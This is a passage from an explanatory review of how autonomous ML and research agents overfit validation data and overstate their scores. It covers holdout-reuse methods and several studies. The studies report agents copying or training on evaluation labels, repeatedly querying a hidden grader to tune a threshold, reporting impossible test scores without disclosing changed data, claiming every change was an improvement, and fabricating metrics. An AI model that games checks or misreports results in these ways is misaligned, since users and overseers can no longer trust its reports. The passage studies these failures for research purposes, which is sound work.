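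If the 100 models made independent mistakes on the 200 customers, any two would match on about 66% of the rows, and the best model would look about 7 points too good. If they match on 91% instead, the best looks about 4 points too good. An agent that changes one setting at a time probably produces candidates at least this similar. Mania and colleagues say it is an open question whether models outside image classification are as alike.

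The size of the held-out set also matters. According to Mania and colleagues, ImageNet's 50,000 held-out images are enough to score about 257,000 models fixed in advance, with a 95% chance that every score is within one point of the true value. Taking the similarity between models into account raises that number at least fourfold, but an agent with 200 rows has no comparable protection.

### The Ladder and the reusable holdout

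Whoever holds the labels can also limit what each score reveals. Blum and Hardt's Ladder does this for a leaderboard by releasing a new score only when a submission clearly beats the previous best:

1. Choose a margin, and record the best score so far.
2. Score the new submission privately.
3. If it beats the best score by more than the margin, round the new score, publish it and record it as the best.
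4. Otherwise publish the old best score again.

The random-guess attack depends on seeing small lucky differences, and the Ladder hides most of them. Accuracy can't go above 100%, so the published score can rise by a given amount only a limited number of times, and the competitor can see only a limited number of different score histories, however many submissions they make. Blum and Hardt use this to prove that the error in the published best score is at most on the order of (log(*kn*)/*n*)^(1/3). *Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) improved the rate from 1/*n*^(1/3) to 1/*n*^0.4 with a randomised version.

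Blum and Hardt also made a version of the Ladder that sets its own margin from a paired comparison with the previous best model. In simulations with 4,000 labels, it resisted the attack, while scores became badly inflated on a leaderboard that published every one. When they replayed 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle competition on photo quality, the rankings hardly changed. This shows that the Ladder does little harm to honest competitors, but it is weak evidence of protection against overfitting, because there was little overfitting in that competition.

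Blum and Hardt suggest that many analysts behave like the Ladder without knowing it, because they use held-out data only to check whether their latest model is well above the previous best. The keep-or-discard loop of autoresearch comes close to this, but the agent normally sees the exact score after every experiment, including the failures, and it may keep a change that improves the score by any amount.

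Dwork and colleagues' reusable holdout, which they call Thresholdout, answers a wider range of questions. A program holds the held-out rows, and the analyst can only send it queries, such as a request for a model's accuracy. For each query, the program does the following:

1. It calculates the answer on the training rows and on the held-out rows.
2. If the two differ by less than a threshold, such as 0.04, with some random noise added to the comparison, it returns the training answer.
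3. If they differ by more, it returns the held-out answer with a little noise, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget is gone, it stops answering.

For the phone company's tree, the program would compare 100% with about 78%, find a large gap and return a number near 78%. For a model that doesn't overfit, the analyst learns only that the training score is roughly right. Hardt says the number of safe uses grows roughly as the square of the number of held-out rows. Only queries that expose overfitting count against that limit, and the analyst can ask far more of the others. In the coin-flip simulation, the program prevented the false 63%. When Dwork and colleagues made 20 of the columns slightly informative, the analyst could still build a good classifier from them.

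These guarantees need a lot of data. With 200 rows and 100 submissions, Blum and Hardt's bound for the Ladder allows an error of more than 50 points whatever the margin, which is too large to be useful. Dwork and colleagues used less noise in their simulation than their proof requires. Both methods also depend on hiding the labels from the analyst, but an agent that can open the file can read the labels without sending queries.

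### Describing a strategy in 32 tokens

Most of this evidence comes from people, but Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, tested whether coding agents overfit their validation sets and tried to explain why they mostly don't. They suggest that a good modelling strategy can be described in a few words. An agent may look at hundreds of scores, but it often ends up with a familiar kind of model with a few settings, and a description that short can't contain much information about particular validation rows.

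Claude Opus, a language model made by Anthropic, played three separate roles. As the explorer, it edited a training script for up to several hundred rounds and received a validation score for each model, but never saw the validation examples. Each time the explorer reached a new best score, a compressor read the record of its work and described the strategy in at most 64 tokens, and again in at most 32. A reproducer with no memory of the earlier work then received only the description and the training data, without any validation scores or the explorer's code.

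One description for CIFAR-10 gave the number and width of the network's layers, the learning rate, the batch size and a few other settings. Others were in a shorthand that only a specialist or another language model could read. The counts below are for the 32-token descriptions. A reproduction counted as successful if its validation result was no more than 5% worse, in relative terms, than the explorer's.

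| Task | Validation examples | New best scores | Reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income from census records | 50,000 | 4 | 4 |
| Synthetic gene expression | 20,000 | 4 | 4 |
| Sentiment of short texts (SST-2) | 20,000 | 4 | 4 |
| Photographs, 10 classes (CIFAR-10) | 5,000 | 8 | 7 |
| Photographs, 1,000 classes (ImageNet) | 25,000 | 7 | 5 |
| Image generation (CIFAR-100) | 5,000 | 5 | 5 |
| Which of two answers people prefer | 5,000 | 4 | 4 |
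| Language modelling (WikiText-103) | 5 million tokens | 5 | 5 |

That makes 38 of 41, the same total as with the 64-token descriptions. The content of the descriptions did matter, because in a check on six of the tasks, reproducers given an empty description only got about as far as the explorer's first attempt. On WikiText-103, the strategy still worked when its description was cut to 16 tokens but failed at 8, when the description lost the batch size and other settings.

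The 5% criterion is generous because it allows a model with 94% accuracy to drop almost 5 points, which is more than the overfitting one would expect from a validation set of this size. The holdout, a further set of examples on which the explorer never received scores, provides more direct evidence. The explorer's holdout results stayed close to its validation results on all eight tasks.

Bertran and colleagues then stopped giving the explorer scores and gave it only one bit of feedback after each attempt, indicating whether the model had beaten the best so far. They based this on the Ladder, though their version has no margin and publishes no scores. On all eight tasks, the explorer did as well as before on the holdout or slightly better. The agents seem to have had little use for the exact scores. On the five classification tasks, where the researchers allowed at most 50 attempts and seven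 improvements, validation and holdout accuracy differed by 0.0 to 1.9 points.

Large validation sets probably account for much of this. If 50 independent CIFAR-10 models each had a true accuracy of 94%, the best score among them on 5,000 images would be less than one point too high. The study shows that these agents came nowhere near the worst case of √(50/5,000), or 10 points, but not that an agent could safely try 50 models on 200 rows.

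### The description-length bound

A simple proof links short descriptions to trustworthy scores. Suppose there are *M* possible descriptions, listed before anyone looks at the validation data, and each leads to one model.

1. Take one description. Its model doesn't depend on the validation rows, so the ordinary argument for held-out data applies. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on averages, the probability that its validation error on *n* rows is more than ε away from its true error is at most 2e^(−2*n*ε²).
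2. The probability that this happens for at least one of the *M* models is at most *M* times as large.
3. Set that total equal to a small probability δ, such as 0.05, and solve for ε.

The result is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every one of the *M* validation errors is within

ε = √(ln(2*M*/δ) / (2*n*))

of the truth. The agent can choose among the *M* models in any way it likes, including by looking at its scores, because the bound covers all of them at once. Since only the logarithm of *M* counts, ε depends on the length of the description.

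For one-bit feedback, *M* is the number of ways the improvements can fall among the attempts. The first attempt always counts as an improvement, so with limits of 50 attempts and seven improvements, the other six can fall among the remaining 49 attempts in about 14 million ways. On 5,000 validation rows, and with δ divided among the seven possible improvements, the bound is 2.4 points for the first model and 4.7 for the seventh. A tighter calculation for classification roughly halves the 4.7-point bound on CIFAR-10. The researchers have to fix both limits in advance, because choosing them after seeing the results would invalidate the proof. On the phone company's 200 rows, the original calculation gives 12 points for the first model and 23 for the seventh.

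The bound for the written descriptions is much weaker because it counts every possible string of tokens, including nonsense. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a 32-token description and 5,000 rows, it is almost 20 points. It also applies only to the reproducer's model, so if the reproducer matches the explorer, that is evidence about the explorer's model but not a guarantee.

Both bounds assume that the agent learns about the validation data only through the permitted channel, but a language model may have already seen a public dataset during training. Bertran and colleagues think this is unlikely to explain their results, since the explorers improved gradually and very short descriptions failed, but they accept that only newer datasets could settle the question.

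### Agents that could open the validation set

In a last experiment, Bertran and colleagues tried to make the agents overfit. They told the explorer its sole objective was to maximise the validation score, and let its code load the validation examples and labels. For several tasks they also used much smaller validation sets, down to 200 images for CIFAR-10, or added wrong labels. The explorers began to train on the validation data. Of 102 new best scores, 38 were more than 10% better in relative terms than the same model's holdout result.

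Reproducers with 128-token descriptions and no validation data couldn't match any of those 38 scores to within 5%. They also failed to match 6 of the other 64. Using failed reproduction as a test for overfitting would therefore flag all 38 overfitted scores and wrongly flag 9% of the others.

The experiment changed the instructions, the access and often the data at once, so we can't tell how much of the overfitting came from the aggressive prompt. Every exploit relied on direct access to the validation examples, which the explorers in the main experiments didn't have. The overfitting was also the crudest kind, and the test may be worse at catching a model that gained two or three points from repeated selection.

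Reproducing the result would also fail to reveal leakage that is already in the data. The instruction "Use the final-bill column" is only a few tokens long, and a reproducer at the phone company would find the same column in its training rows and get the same false score.

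## How a near-perfect score ends the search for a better model

Nearly every agent loop has a rule for stopping, and an inflated score does further damage when that rule depends on it. The phone company's agent stopped after one tree because its score of 100% was above the 95% target.

### Stopping rules on the 1,000 rows

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends that a loop have several independent ways to end. Apart from errors that no retry can fix, they are:

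- Target reached: a check confirms that the agent has met the goal. The guide treats this as the only successful ending.
- No recent improvement: the last few rounds produced no measurable change.
- Budget spent: the loop has used up its rounds (typically 20 to 50), its tokens, its time or its money.

In *Goal-Persistent Coding Agents as Scientific Performance Engineers* (2026), the agent reached its first goal in a run of under 19 minutes. A spending cap stopped the run for its second goal after 35 minutes, and the agent stated that it was not yet declaring completion.

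The table shows the rules applied to the phone company's data. The limit for the second rule, about 15 experiments in a row without improvement, comes from the Quran recitation loop.

| Rule | Agent scores on the training rows (100%) | Agent scores on held-out rows (78%) |
|---|---|---|
| Reach 95% | Stops after the first tree | Keeps working |
| 15 experiments without improvement | Stops after the 16th experiment and keeps the first tree | Starts counting again whenever a better model appears |
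| Budget spent | Uses the whole budget and keeps the first tree | Keeps the best model it found |

Once the first tree scores 100% on the training rows, no later model can beat it, so the agent discards later models however well they would do on new customers. A tie-break in favour of simpler models hardly helps, because a simpler model would also have to score 100% on those rows to tie. With a larger budget, the agent would just try and discard more models.

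An agent that scored its models on held-out rows would almost certainly never reach 95%, because of the 87.5% limit worked out earlier. Its run would end under one of the other two rules, and it would have to report that it had missed the target.

A more sophisticated stopping rule would make the same mistake. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Scaling*, model the decision with what they call headroom, the distance *g* between the best score so far and a reference level for the task. Another step is worth its cost *c* if

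π × μ(*g*) > *c*

where π is the chance that the step produces a new best score and μ(*g*) is the expected size of the improvement. They assume that π never rises as time passes or as a run goes longer without improving, and that μ never falls as headroom grows. Under those assumptions they prove that once headroom is small enough, stopping is the best choice however recently the run improved.

A training score of 100% leaves no room for improvement, so the agent is right to stop searching given that score. But the tree could actually improve by 9.5 points (87.5 − 78).

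### AgentPressureBench

Chen, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *Chasing the Public Score*, ran a pilot that closely resembles the phone company's case. They took census records for 1,000 people and asked agents to predict a yes-or-no label for each person. They split the records into 600 for training, 200 for "public" evaluation and 200 kept private. The agents received the training and public files, both with labels, but never saw the private file.

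In each round the agent wrote a script that trained a classifier and predicted the labels of the public rows. An automated user then reported the accuracy, mentioned a target of 95% and asked for a better result. A run lasted up to 10 rounds and ended early only if the public score reached 100%.

OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 each did five runs, and all 10 reached 100% accuracy on the public rows but averaged about 81% on the private rows. In every run, the agent had used the public labels as a shortcut. One of GPT-5.4's scripts trained a sensible classifier, then checked whether the evaluation file had a label column and, if it did, submitted that column as its predictions. On average, GPT-5.4 first took a shortcut in round 1.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 in round 3.6.

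The full benchmark, AgentPressureBench, has 34 tasks adapted from Kaggle competitions on tables, text and images. Thirteen agents attempted each task three times, for a total of 1,326 runs of up to 30 rounds each. A language model judged whether the agents' code used the public labels as a shortcut, and its judgments matched those of the majority of human annotators on 92% of a sample.

The paper reports shortcuts in 403 runs across all 34 tasks, but its conclusion gives the number as 462. The lower figure is probably right, because the published rates for GPT models (61.0% of 408 runs) and Claude models (27.3% of 510) amount to about 388 runs, and the other four agents rarely took shortcuts.

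The phone company's agent, which had one table, made the related but different mistake of never setting any rows aside. Chen and colleagues gave the agents a separate evaluation file. In 47% of the rounds with shortcuts, the agents trained on that file's labels, which made the public score a training score. In 53%, they copied the labels into their predictions, so the score did not measure a model at all. Some rounds had both shortcuts. On a task of locating characters in images of Japanese documents, Claude Opus 4.6 finished with a public score of 1.00 and a private score of 0.00.

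### Who ended the runs

Chen and colleagues report that many GPT runs stopped soon after reaching a perfect public score. Among runs with shortcuts, only 6.8% of GPT runs continued to the 30-round limit, compared with 33.1% of Claude runs, and the rest ended on a perfect score.

The agents could not end a run, so the difference between GPT and Claude models does not show that GPT models were satisfied sooner. The agents' instructions said that there was no finish action, and when the public score was perfect, the automated user announced it and added "Stop here". The difference probably comes from the models' shortcuts. GPT models mostly copied the labels, which gives a perfect score at once, while Claude models mostly trained on them, which may not.

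The benchmark therefore shows what happens when a harness stops at a false perfect score, but it does not show that an agent would choose to stop there.

Some evidence suggests that ending runs early kept agents from reaching better scores. For each task, Chen and colleagues ranked the agents from 0 (worst) to 1 (best) by their highest private score in any round. Copying labels in one round can't lower that score, but ending the run prevents the agent from improving it. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.3 Codex took shortcuts in 97.1% and 91.2% of their runs, and their average ranks were only 0.58 and 0.54. Chen and colleagues attribute this to runs that ended before the agents had explored much. That is plausible, though the models differ in other ways too. Across all 13 agents, however, those with better ranks took more shortcuts, with a rank correlation of 0.77 after five rounds and 0.72 after 30.

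### Pressure from the user

Chen and colleagues also varied the automated user's tone. They ran each of four agents once on each of three tasks, for 12 runs per setting.

| Tone | Runs with a shortcut by round 5 | Average round of first shortcut | Private rank (1 is best) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite | 3 of 12 | 19.67 | 0.92 |
| Firm | 7 of 12 | 8.17 | 0.44 |
| Insistent (the default) | 9 of 12 | 4.08 | 0.33 |
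| Abusive | 5 of 12 | 12.17 | 0.31 |

As users went from polite to insistent, the agents took shortcuts earlier and got worse private results. They took shortcuts later with the abusive user than with the insistent one, but their private results were no better. Private performance peaked at low pressure in Chen and colleagues' figures, although they write that it peaked at medium pressure. Each row has only 12 runs, so small differences mean little.

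Another comparison kept the insistent user and changed the instructions. All 12 runs took a shortcut under the default wording. When the instructions asked the agent to treat the public labels as a held-out test set, 9 of 12 runs still took a shortcut. When the instructions forbade using the labels for training, tuning or direct prediction, 1 of 12 did, though with so few runs the true rate could still be as high as 38%.

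These agents could usually work without the shortcut when told to. On a task of writing out Russian text as it would be spoken, Claude Sonnet 4.6 first proposed using the answer column, then reread the ban and went back to ordinary rules. It scored 97% on both the public and the private rows. Under the default instructions it had scored 100% on the public rows and 97% on the private ones, so the shortcut had inflated the public score by three points without changing the private score.

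### Satisfied with an honest score

The MLE-bench agents mentioned earlier stopped early although the checking tool gave them no score. Agents can also stop early when they receive a correct score. In the AutoEvolver project, Liu, Yang and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 three mathematical problems, each with a scoring script (*Can Coding Agents Optimize Algorithms Autonomously?*, 2026). One problem was to fit 26 circles into a square with the largest possible sum of radii. The agent reached 2.50, remarked that "this is a good result" and was ready to stop.

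The researchers told the agent that the best known result was 2.6359 and that they believed it could do better. It switched to methods it had not tried before, reached 2.619, and ended at 2.63598844, just above the best published value of 2.63598308.

On another problem, where lower is better, the agent announced a "final result" of 0.38087447. This beat the published record of 0.38087532, and the agent had checked with several methods that small changes didn't improve it. The researchers asked for more rounds and larger improvements. The agent at first insisted that its solution was probably the best possible, but then found that dividing the problem more finely gave better values, and eventually reached 0.38086945.

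Liu and colleagues conclude that agents settle for results that seem good enough and that raising the target makes them resume work. But they had no comparison run in which the agent was only told to continue, and their second prompt contained no number. *PerfAgent* (2026), a system that makes agents speed up existing code, provides some support for the importance of a target. Its developers found that asking an agent to keep going was not enough, because without a concrete target it tended to stop again after a marginal change.

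This remedy would not have worked on the phone company's agent. The researchers could ask for a score above 2.50, but a user who believes a model is 100% accurate cannot ask for a higher score.

### Finishing with most of the budget left

Some agents stop early even when they know they have plenty of attempts left. *AgentGA* (2026) allowed a single agent 180 experiments in each of 16 modelling competitions. In 14 competitions, the agent stopped before using 90% of its allowance, after a median of 22.5 scored experiments. Most of these agents said they stopped because their results had converged or the remaining differences were noise, and one called its decision "a justified early stop".

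But 11 of the 14 agents found their best score in the last fifth of their experiments, which suggests they were still improving when they stopped. The full AgentGA system, which keeps launching new agents, went on to find a better development score in 11 of the 14 competitions.

Zheng and colleagues studied the same habit in 665 runs by seven models on 36 research and engineering tasks. The agent ended 66% of the runs itself, at a median of 32% of the time allowed. The researchers compared repeated runs of the same model on the same task at the same point, and found that agents were more likely to stop if they had just submitted work, whether or not it was an improvement, but no more likely to stop if their current score was higher. The last submission before a stop was a new best only 26% of the time, compared with 47% for the other submissions in the same runs.

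Comparable runs that kept working gained another 4.8 points out of 100 by the deadline, so the agents that stopped gave up improvements. But the comparison left out runs once they had reached the maximum score. It shows that agents often finish early without a perfect score, but it doesn't show how they react to one.

Models differ widely in how often they end a run themselves. GPT-5.5 did so in 97% of its runs and GLM-5.2 in only 38%. In other settings, agents carry on for too long. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) gave models a search tool that kept failing. They answered on the last action of their stated budget, whether it was eight or 16, and were no more successful with the larger budget. *Termination Lag* (2026) also reports coding agents that solve a task early but keep working.

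### Improvement claimed in all 54 cycles

When a false score can stop an agent too soon, making the agent continue is not enough. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (Park and Choi, 2026) shows why. In nine runs of six cycles each, an agent edited a website's sign-up pages, and simulated visitors, hidden from the agent, determined the number of sign-ups.

The agent claimed that its change was an improvement in all 54 cycles. In 56% of them, sign-ups stayed the same or fell.

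The results depended on how the loop decided whether to keep a change. In three runs, it relied on the agent's own judgment and kept every change. Average sign-ups rose from 33 to a peak of 95, then fell to 77 as later changes reduced them. In three others, the loop kept a change only if measured sign-ups had risen, and sign-ups finished at 113. In the last three, a stronger model read the agent's files and decided, but 44% of the changes it accepted reduced sign-ups. The same model made no such errors on a second task, where it could check the requirements by reading the pages.

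The six-cycle limit ended every run, so the experiment doesn't show when the agent would have stopped. On the phone company's training rows, a no-improvement rule ends the search too soon because no later model can register as better. The experiment does show that the rule can also fail in the opposite direction, since the search never ends if an agent calls every change an improvement. In both cases the signal is the same whatever the agent does, so no stopping rule based on it can work.

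Park and Choi began their study after watching a real web service run a loop of this kind for 61 cycles over six weeks. The loop approved all 57 cycles it evaluated, while sign-ups, payments and web traffic were zero or flat. It kept going after recording the stagnation, because its rules rewarded new analysis.

Park and Choi's controlled experiment is a small pilot with one agent model and three runs per arrangement. The simulated visitors responded to only four page features, with weights the researchers chose, so the 56% applies to this simulation and not to agents in general.

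### False measurement, low target or early finish

The phone company's agent may have stopped for any of three reasons: its score was false, its target was too easy to meet on the training rows, or it tended to stop after its first delivery. The studies above provide evidence for each, but mostly in different settings. In AgentPressureBench, the scores are false and the harness ends the run. AutoEvolver gives its agent accurate scores and, at first, no stated target. In Zheng and colleagues' runs, agents stopped after handing in work, whatever the score.

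The causes may also be connected. Fu's *Early stopping and low-quality delivery in frontier coding agents* describes agents that guess what a grader will check, write a couple of easy tests and declare the task done as soon as those tests pass. On this account, the agent's tendency to finish early leads it to rely on weak measurement. This is one practitioner's impression from training such models, and Fu says the cause is still unclear.

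Agents seem to search well when they have a metric they can trust. In *A case study of evaluating AI agents on a neuroscience data-to-discovery pipeline*, Horstmann, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave agents several steps in the analysis of fly behaviour. For locating points on the flies' bodies, the agents had labelled examples and a clear metric, and every run that produced more than one version improved on its first. For tracking whole flies through a video, they had neither and had to judge their own output, and four of eight runs ended with something worse than their first attempt. Even with labels and a metric, one agent stopped training a model after three passes over the data because it had supposedly "plateaued", then switched to a method that did worse at first.

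*Compiled Agency* (Huang and Xiao, 2026) provides the closest test of whether a near-perfect score causes agents to stop. Huang and Xiao asked agents to write programs that play games, gave them no stated budget or deadline, and let them decide when to stop. The agents knew that the final exam would use new instances of the game, such as freshly generated levels. Most sessions used a small dungeon game. In 91% of these, the agent never saw its program clear 95% or more of a test batch, and how much work it did before stopping depended mainly on which model it was. Agents that did see such a result stopped earlier, usually after some further polishing.

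This pattern fits two explanations: a near-perfect score ends the search, or agents habitually work for about the same length of time. But a near-perfect score often means that the program is nearly finished, so the pattern alone can't show that a false score would have the same effect. The agents' tests were often weak evidence, since in 65 of 91 sessions the last check before handing in used only levels that the agent had already tried.

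Huang and Xiao then paused sessions partway through and continued each one as two copies. One copy kept its old validation levels. In the other, they replaced the levels with new ones of the same kind without telling the agent. Nine of the 12 pairs started with Claude Fable 5 finished. In all nine, the copy with new levels produced the better program, scoring an average of 12.4 percentage points higher on the exam. Claude Opus 5 showed no clear difference between the copies, perhaps because most of its programs were already close to perfect. There was also no clear difference for Claude Sonnet 5, which never used the validation levels in several sessions.

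For one model in one game, better measurement led to a better program. The experiment compared the finished programs, so the gain could have come from choosing better changes, stopping later, or both. None of these studies gave the same agent a training score in one run and a held-out score in another to compare when it stopped.

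## How far agents' reported scores exceed independent measurements

To find out how far to trust an agent's score, someone has to measure the same model again on data the agent could not use. The difference between the two numbers is

gap = reported score − independent score

If the agent's tree at the phone company does about as well on new customers as the tree rebuilt from 800 rows, its gap is 100 − 78, or 22 points. For metrics where lower is better, the gap is the independent measurement minus the reported score.

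A benchmark that records only the independent score can't show how far an agent's reported score exceeds it. MLE-bench, for example, grades the predictions that an agent submits. Two agents whose models both get 78% would rank equally, even if one told its user to expect 79% and the other 100%.

A gap in a single run may be due to chance. Suppose an agent honestly measures a score of 78% on 200 held-out rows, and someone else scores the same model on a different 200. The two scores will differ by more than four points about a third of the time. Researchers therefore need many runs, or gaps too large to be explained by chance, to show that agents report inflated scores.

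The gap also excludes any error that both measurements share. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, agents built models to predict flight delays, and the researchers scored those models on a million flights that no agent could see. The task description said the data gave each flight's scheduled departure time, but it actually gave the time the flight left, which can reveal part of the answer in both the training data and the hidden flights. An agent's score could therefore match the independent one and still overstate how well anyone can predict delays in advance. *LeakBench* (2026), an audit of agents that build clinical models, addresses this problem by computing a second score without the leakage. On one synthetic task, two simple agents seemed to get better at finding the relevant patients, but the whole improvement came from leakage.

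### 162 claims about financial models

Everesteer, a company that runs a prediction platform for agents, recorded both the agents' reported scores and independent measurements for the same models. For *LLM Agent Performance on Obfuscated Financial Data*, its researchers gave agents historical data on futures, which are contracts to trade something at a later date. They hid the names and dates so that a language model couldn't use what it remembered about past markets. Each row described one contract on one day with 178 features, and the agents had to predict how the contracts would rank by volatility-adjusted returns over the following 20 trading days.

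The independent score was the rank correlation between predictions and outcomes, calculated for each day and averaged over four later periods of about a year each. A perfect ranking would score 1 and a random one about 0. Markets are hard to predict, and on most prompts the typical model scored between 0.10 and 0.13.

Four Claude models each attempted ten prompts five times. The first prompt specified the model and left only the choice of features to the agent. Later prompts left more decisions to the agent, such as the type of model and how to validate it, and the last one specified only "a model which scores high". Nobody intervened during a run. Of the 200 runs, 184 produced usable predictions, and in 162 of those the agent reported a score it had measured on data it held out itself.

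In 39 of the 162 runs, the agent reported a score more than 0.2 above the independent measurement. For a model that actually scores 0.11, that means a reported score above 0.31, more than 2.8 times the actual score.

| Model | Runs with a claim | Median claim minus independent score | Claims more than 0.2 too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 45 | −0.009 | 0 |
| Opus 5.5 | 45 | −0.004 | 5 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 42 | +0.014 | 18 |
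| Haiku 4.5 | 30 | +0.243 | 16 |

Of Sonnet's 42 claims, 18 were far too high. Its median is still almost as low as Opus's because its other claims were mostly accurate. A user who runs the agent once cannot tell from the reported score alone whether it is accurate or far too high.

Most of the difference came from how the agents chose their held-out days. In 115 runs, the agent validated on days in time order, and the median reported score was 0.009 below the independent score. In 59 of these runs, the agent also used the held-out days to choose settings, yet the reported scores were at most 0.037 too high. The only exceptions among the 115 were three Haiku runs whose reported scores the researchers couldn't explain. When agents held out random days, 26 of 28 reported scores were more than 0.2 too high.

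Random days were one source of error, but at least ten of the 39 inflated claims came from runs that fit neither description. In one run, Haiku used other future outcomes as features, although those columns were blank in the file it had to predict. It reported a score of 0.87, but the independently measured score was 0.017.

### Nearly the same answer on neighbouring days

Random days are a poor test here because the labels for consecutive days overlap. Each day's label covers returns from 2 to 21 trading days later, so it shares 19 of its 20 daily returns with the next day's label. The features also barely change overnight.

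If an agent holds out a random fifth of the days, a held-out day has at least one neighbour in the training set about 96% of the time. The model can then do well by matching a contract to the same contract from the day before and repeating its label, much as the nearest-neighbour classifier copied coin flips. This advantage disappears when the model predicts the later years, because it has no neighbouring days with known outcomes.

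The usual remedy is to leave out enough days between the training and validation periods that their labels can't overlap. The researchers left out 41 trading days between the training data and the first period they scored. Their second prompt told the agents to keep neighbouring days together and leave a gap, and no agent given that prompt overstated its score by more than 0.049.

Several Opus and Fable agents noticed the overlap without being told and chose a safer split. On prompts 3 to 9, Sonnet held out random days in 18 of its 35 runs, while Opus did so in five and Fable in none. The median run took three minutes for Sonnet, 11 for Opus and 15 for Fable.

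The third prompt asked for LightGBM, a widely used program that builds models from many decision trees. The median claim was 0.400 too high for Sonnet and 0.448 too high for Haiku. Sonnet's and Haiku's models scored about half as high as the others when measured independently, with medians of 0.056 and 0.061, against 0.115 for Opus and 0.107 for Fable. A leaky validation score favours settings that memorise neighbouring days, so it may have led these agents to build worse models. The researchers did not test that explanation.

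An independent score can also be misleading if it comes from an unusual period. The platform has a practice year before the four scored periods, and in that year the market ran against its earlier pattern. Of the usable runs, 96% had a negative score in the practice year, while 98% had a positive score in every later period. A comparison with the practice year would have made even careful agents seem to overstate their scores by about 0.15.

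Some agents relied too heavily on their scores from the practice year. In a related experiment where agents staked virtual money on their models, eight reversed their predictions because of these scores, including five whose own validation was positive. Of the 25 stakes on reversed predictions, 24 lost money, compared with 16 of the other 714.

The authors build and operate both the platform and the benchmark model that none of the agents beat. A finding that agents' own scores are unreliable makes a platform with independent scoring more attractive. The authors chose their analyses after seeing the results, and all the runs use the same market history. Still, the main finding rests on simple counts, and the overlapping labels explain it well. Similar errors are likely wherever neighbouring labels overlap, but the share of 39 in 162 depends on this dataset and these prompts.

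### Test scores above a known ceiling

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, found a way to detect some false scores without measuring the model again. They studied AI scientist systems, which carry a research project from the first idea to a finished paper. Their test worked like this:

1. Generate sequences of coloured shapes, and label each one "accept" or "reject" according to a hidden rule.
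2. Flip 20% or 30% of the validation and test labels at random without telling the system. In half of the runs, flip the same share of training labels too.
3. Ask the system to develop a classifier and report its test accuracy.
4. Compare the report with the ceiling. A model that knows the rule perfectly still disagrees with every flipped label, so it scores about 80% or 70%.

With 10,000 test examples, a perfect model would rarely score more than about a point above the ceiling by chance. A much higher score would mean that the system had used the test labels or tested on other data.

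Luo and colleagues ran two open-source systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, 20 times each. Neither system trained on the test data or looked at it to build its model. But four runs of The AI Scientist v2 reported scores above the maximum possible. Two reported 100% where the maximum was 80%, and the other two reported 100% and 97.48% where it was 70%.

The system had run its experiments on smaller samples of the data or on data it had made up, and the finished papers sometimes left this out. The scores could therefore be correct for the data the system used but wrong as answers to the researchers' question. Agent Laboratory did the same in two runs and disclosed it in neither paper. One run reported 71% against a ceiling of 70%, but the other reported 66%, which was below the ceiling, so the researchers could not have detected the change of data from that score.

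The ceiling is a weak check on poor models. Seven of Agent Laboratory's runs scored between 49% and 54%, which is close to guessing. A leak could have raised any of these scores by 15 points and still left it below the ceiling.

A large difference between training and test scores can also come from wrong test labels. In one run, Agent Laboratory honestly reported 99.64% on training data with correct labels and 79.79% on test data with 20% of the labels flipped. The model had probably learned the rule almost perfectly and lost the 20 points because of the flipped labels.

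Both systems also let test scores influence which experiment they reported. Luo and colleagues tested each system's selection step on sets of five experiments that ranked in the same order by training, validation and test results. Each system picked the top experiment about 80% of the time. The researchers then reversed the order of the test scores and changed nothing else. The AI Scientist v2 chose the experiment with the worst training and validation results in 49% of 200 trials, up from none. Agent Laboratory's rate rose from 1% to 10%.

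This is the same selection bias as picking the best of 100 candidates, but it is small here. If five equally good models made independent mistakes on 10,000 test rows, the best score would be about half a point too high.

These problems are hard to see in the finished paper. Luo and colleagues had a language model check 200 projects for data leakage. Half contained leakage, which the researchers had planted in most cases. The model was right 45.5% of the time when it was given only the paper and 80% when it was also given the logs and code. The systems date from 2025, and The AI Scientist v2 used OpenAI's o3-mini to write its code, so newer systems may behave differently.

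### A grader queried 128 times

Sometimes an agent's reported score matches the official one because the agent has used the official grader to build its model. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from AutoResearchEval, its collection of 800 research runs. GLM-5.2, running in the Claude Code harness, was asked to train classifiers on three datasets and built sensible models based on decision trees.

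Such a classifier gives each case a score between 0 and 1, and a threshold decides which label the case gets. The agent wrote a script that tried many thresholds, sent each result to the task's grading service, and kept the threshold with the highest accuracy on the hidden test labels. According to the log, the agent called the grading service 128 times. For one dataset the final threshold was 0.99992, which the agent could hardly have chosen without feedback.

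Fei and colleagues attribute much of the model's lead over the best published result to this search. They did not rescore the model on fresh data, so the size of the inflation is unknown. A threshold is only one number per dataset, which limits how closely it can fit the quirks of a large test set. But the agent had used the grader's labels to choose the model, so the official score was no longer independent, and comparing it with the reported score would have shown no gap.

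AutoResearchEval covers eight combinations of harness and model on 100 tasks drawn from published science. A separate judge agent read each run's code, logs, data and report, and sorted the faults into 45 patterns. One pattern combines fitting to the grader, data leakage and cherry-picked results, so there are no separate rates for the three. The judge found this pattern in 81 of the 800 runs (10.1%) and weaker signs of it in another 48.

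The rate varied from 2 in 100 runs for GPT-5 mini to 17 in 100 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. It also depends on the mix of tasks, because only 30 of the 100 tasks had an explicit numerical target. If all 81 cases came from those 30 tasks, the rate for them would be 34%.

Among broader faults, the judge found circular validation or reliance on shortcuts in 69.0% of runs. In one such run, the agent had to learn how a system changes over time from noisy observations, but it wrote the known equations into its program and reported an error of exactly zero. Made-up metrics, tables or charts appeared in 15.6% of runs, ranging from 3% for Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 to 36% for Qwen3.7-Max.

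These percentages depend on the judge's accuracy. On 50 runs that human experts had also labelled, about 85% of the faults the judge reported matched the experts' labels, and it found about 81% of the faults the experts had identified. Fei and colleagues did not publish the judge's accuracy for each pattern, so the error in the 10.1% is unknown.

### Above 90 in development, 9.9 on new cases

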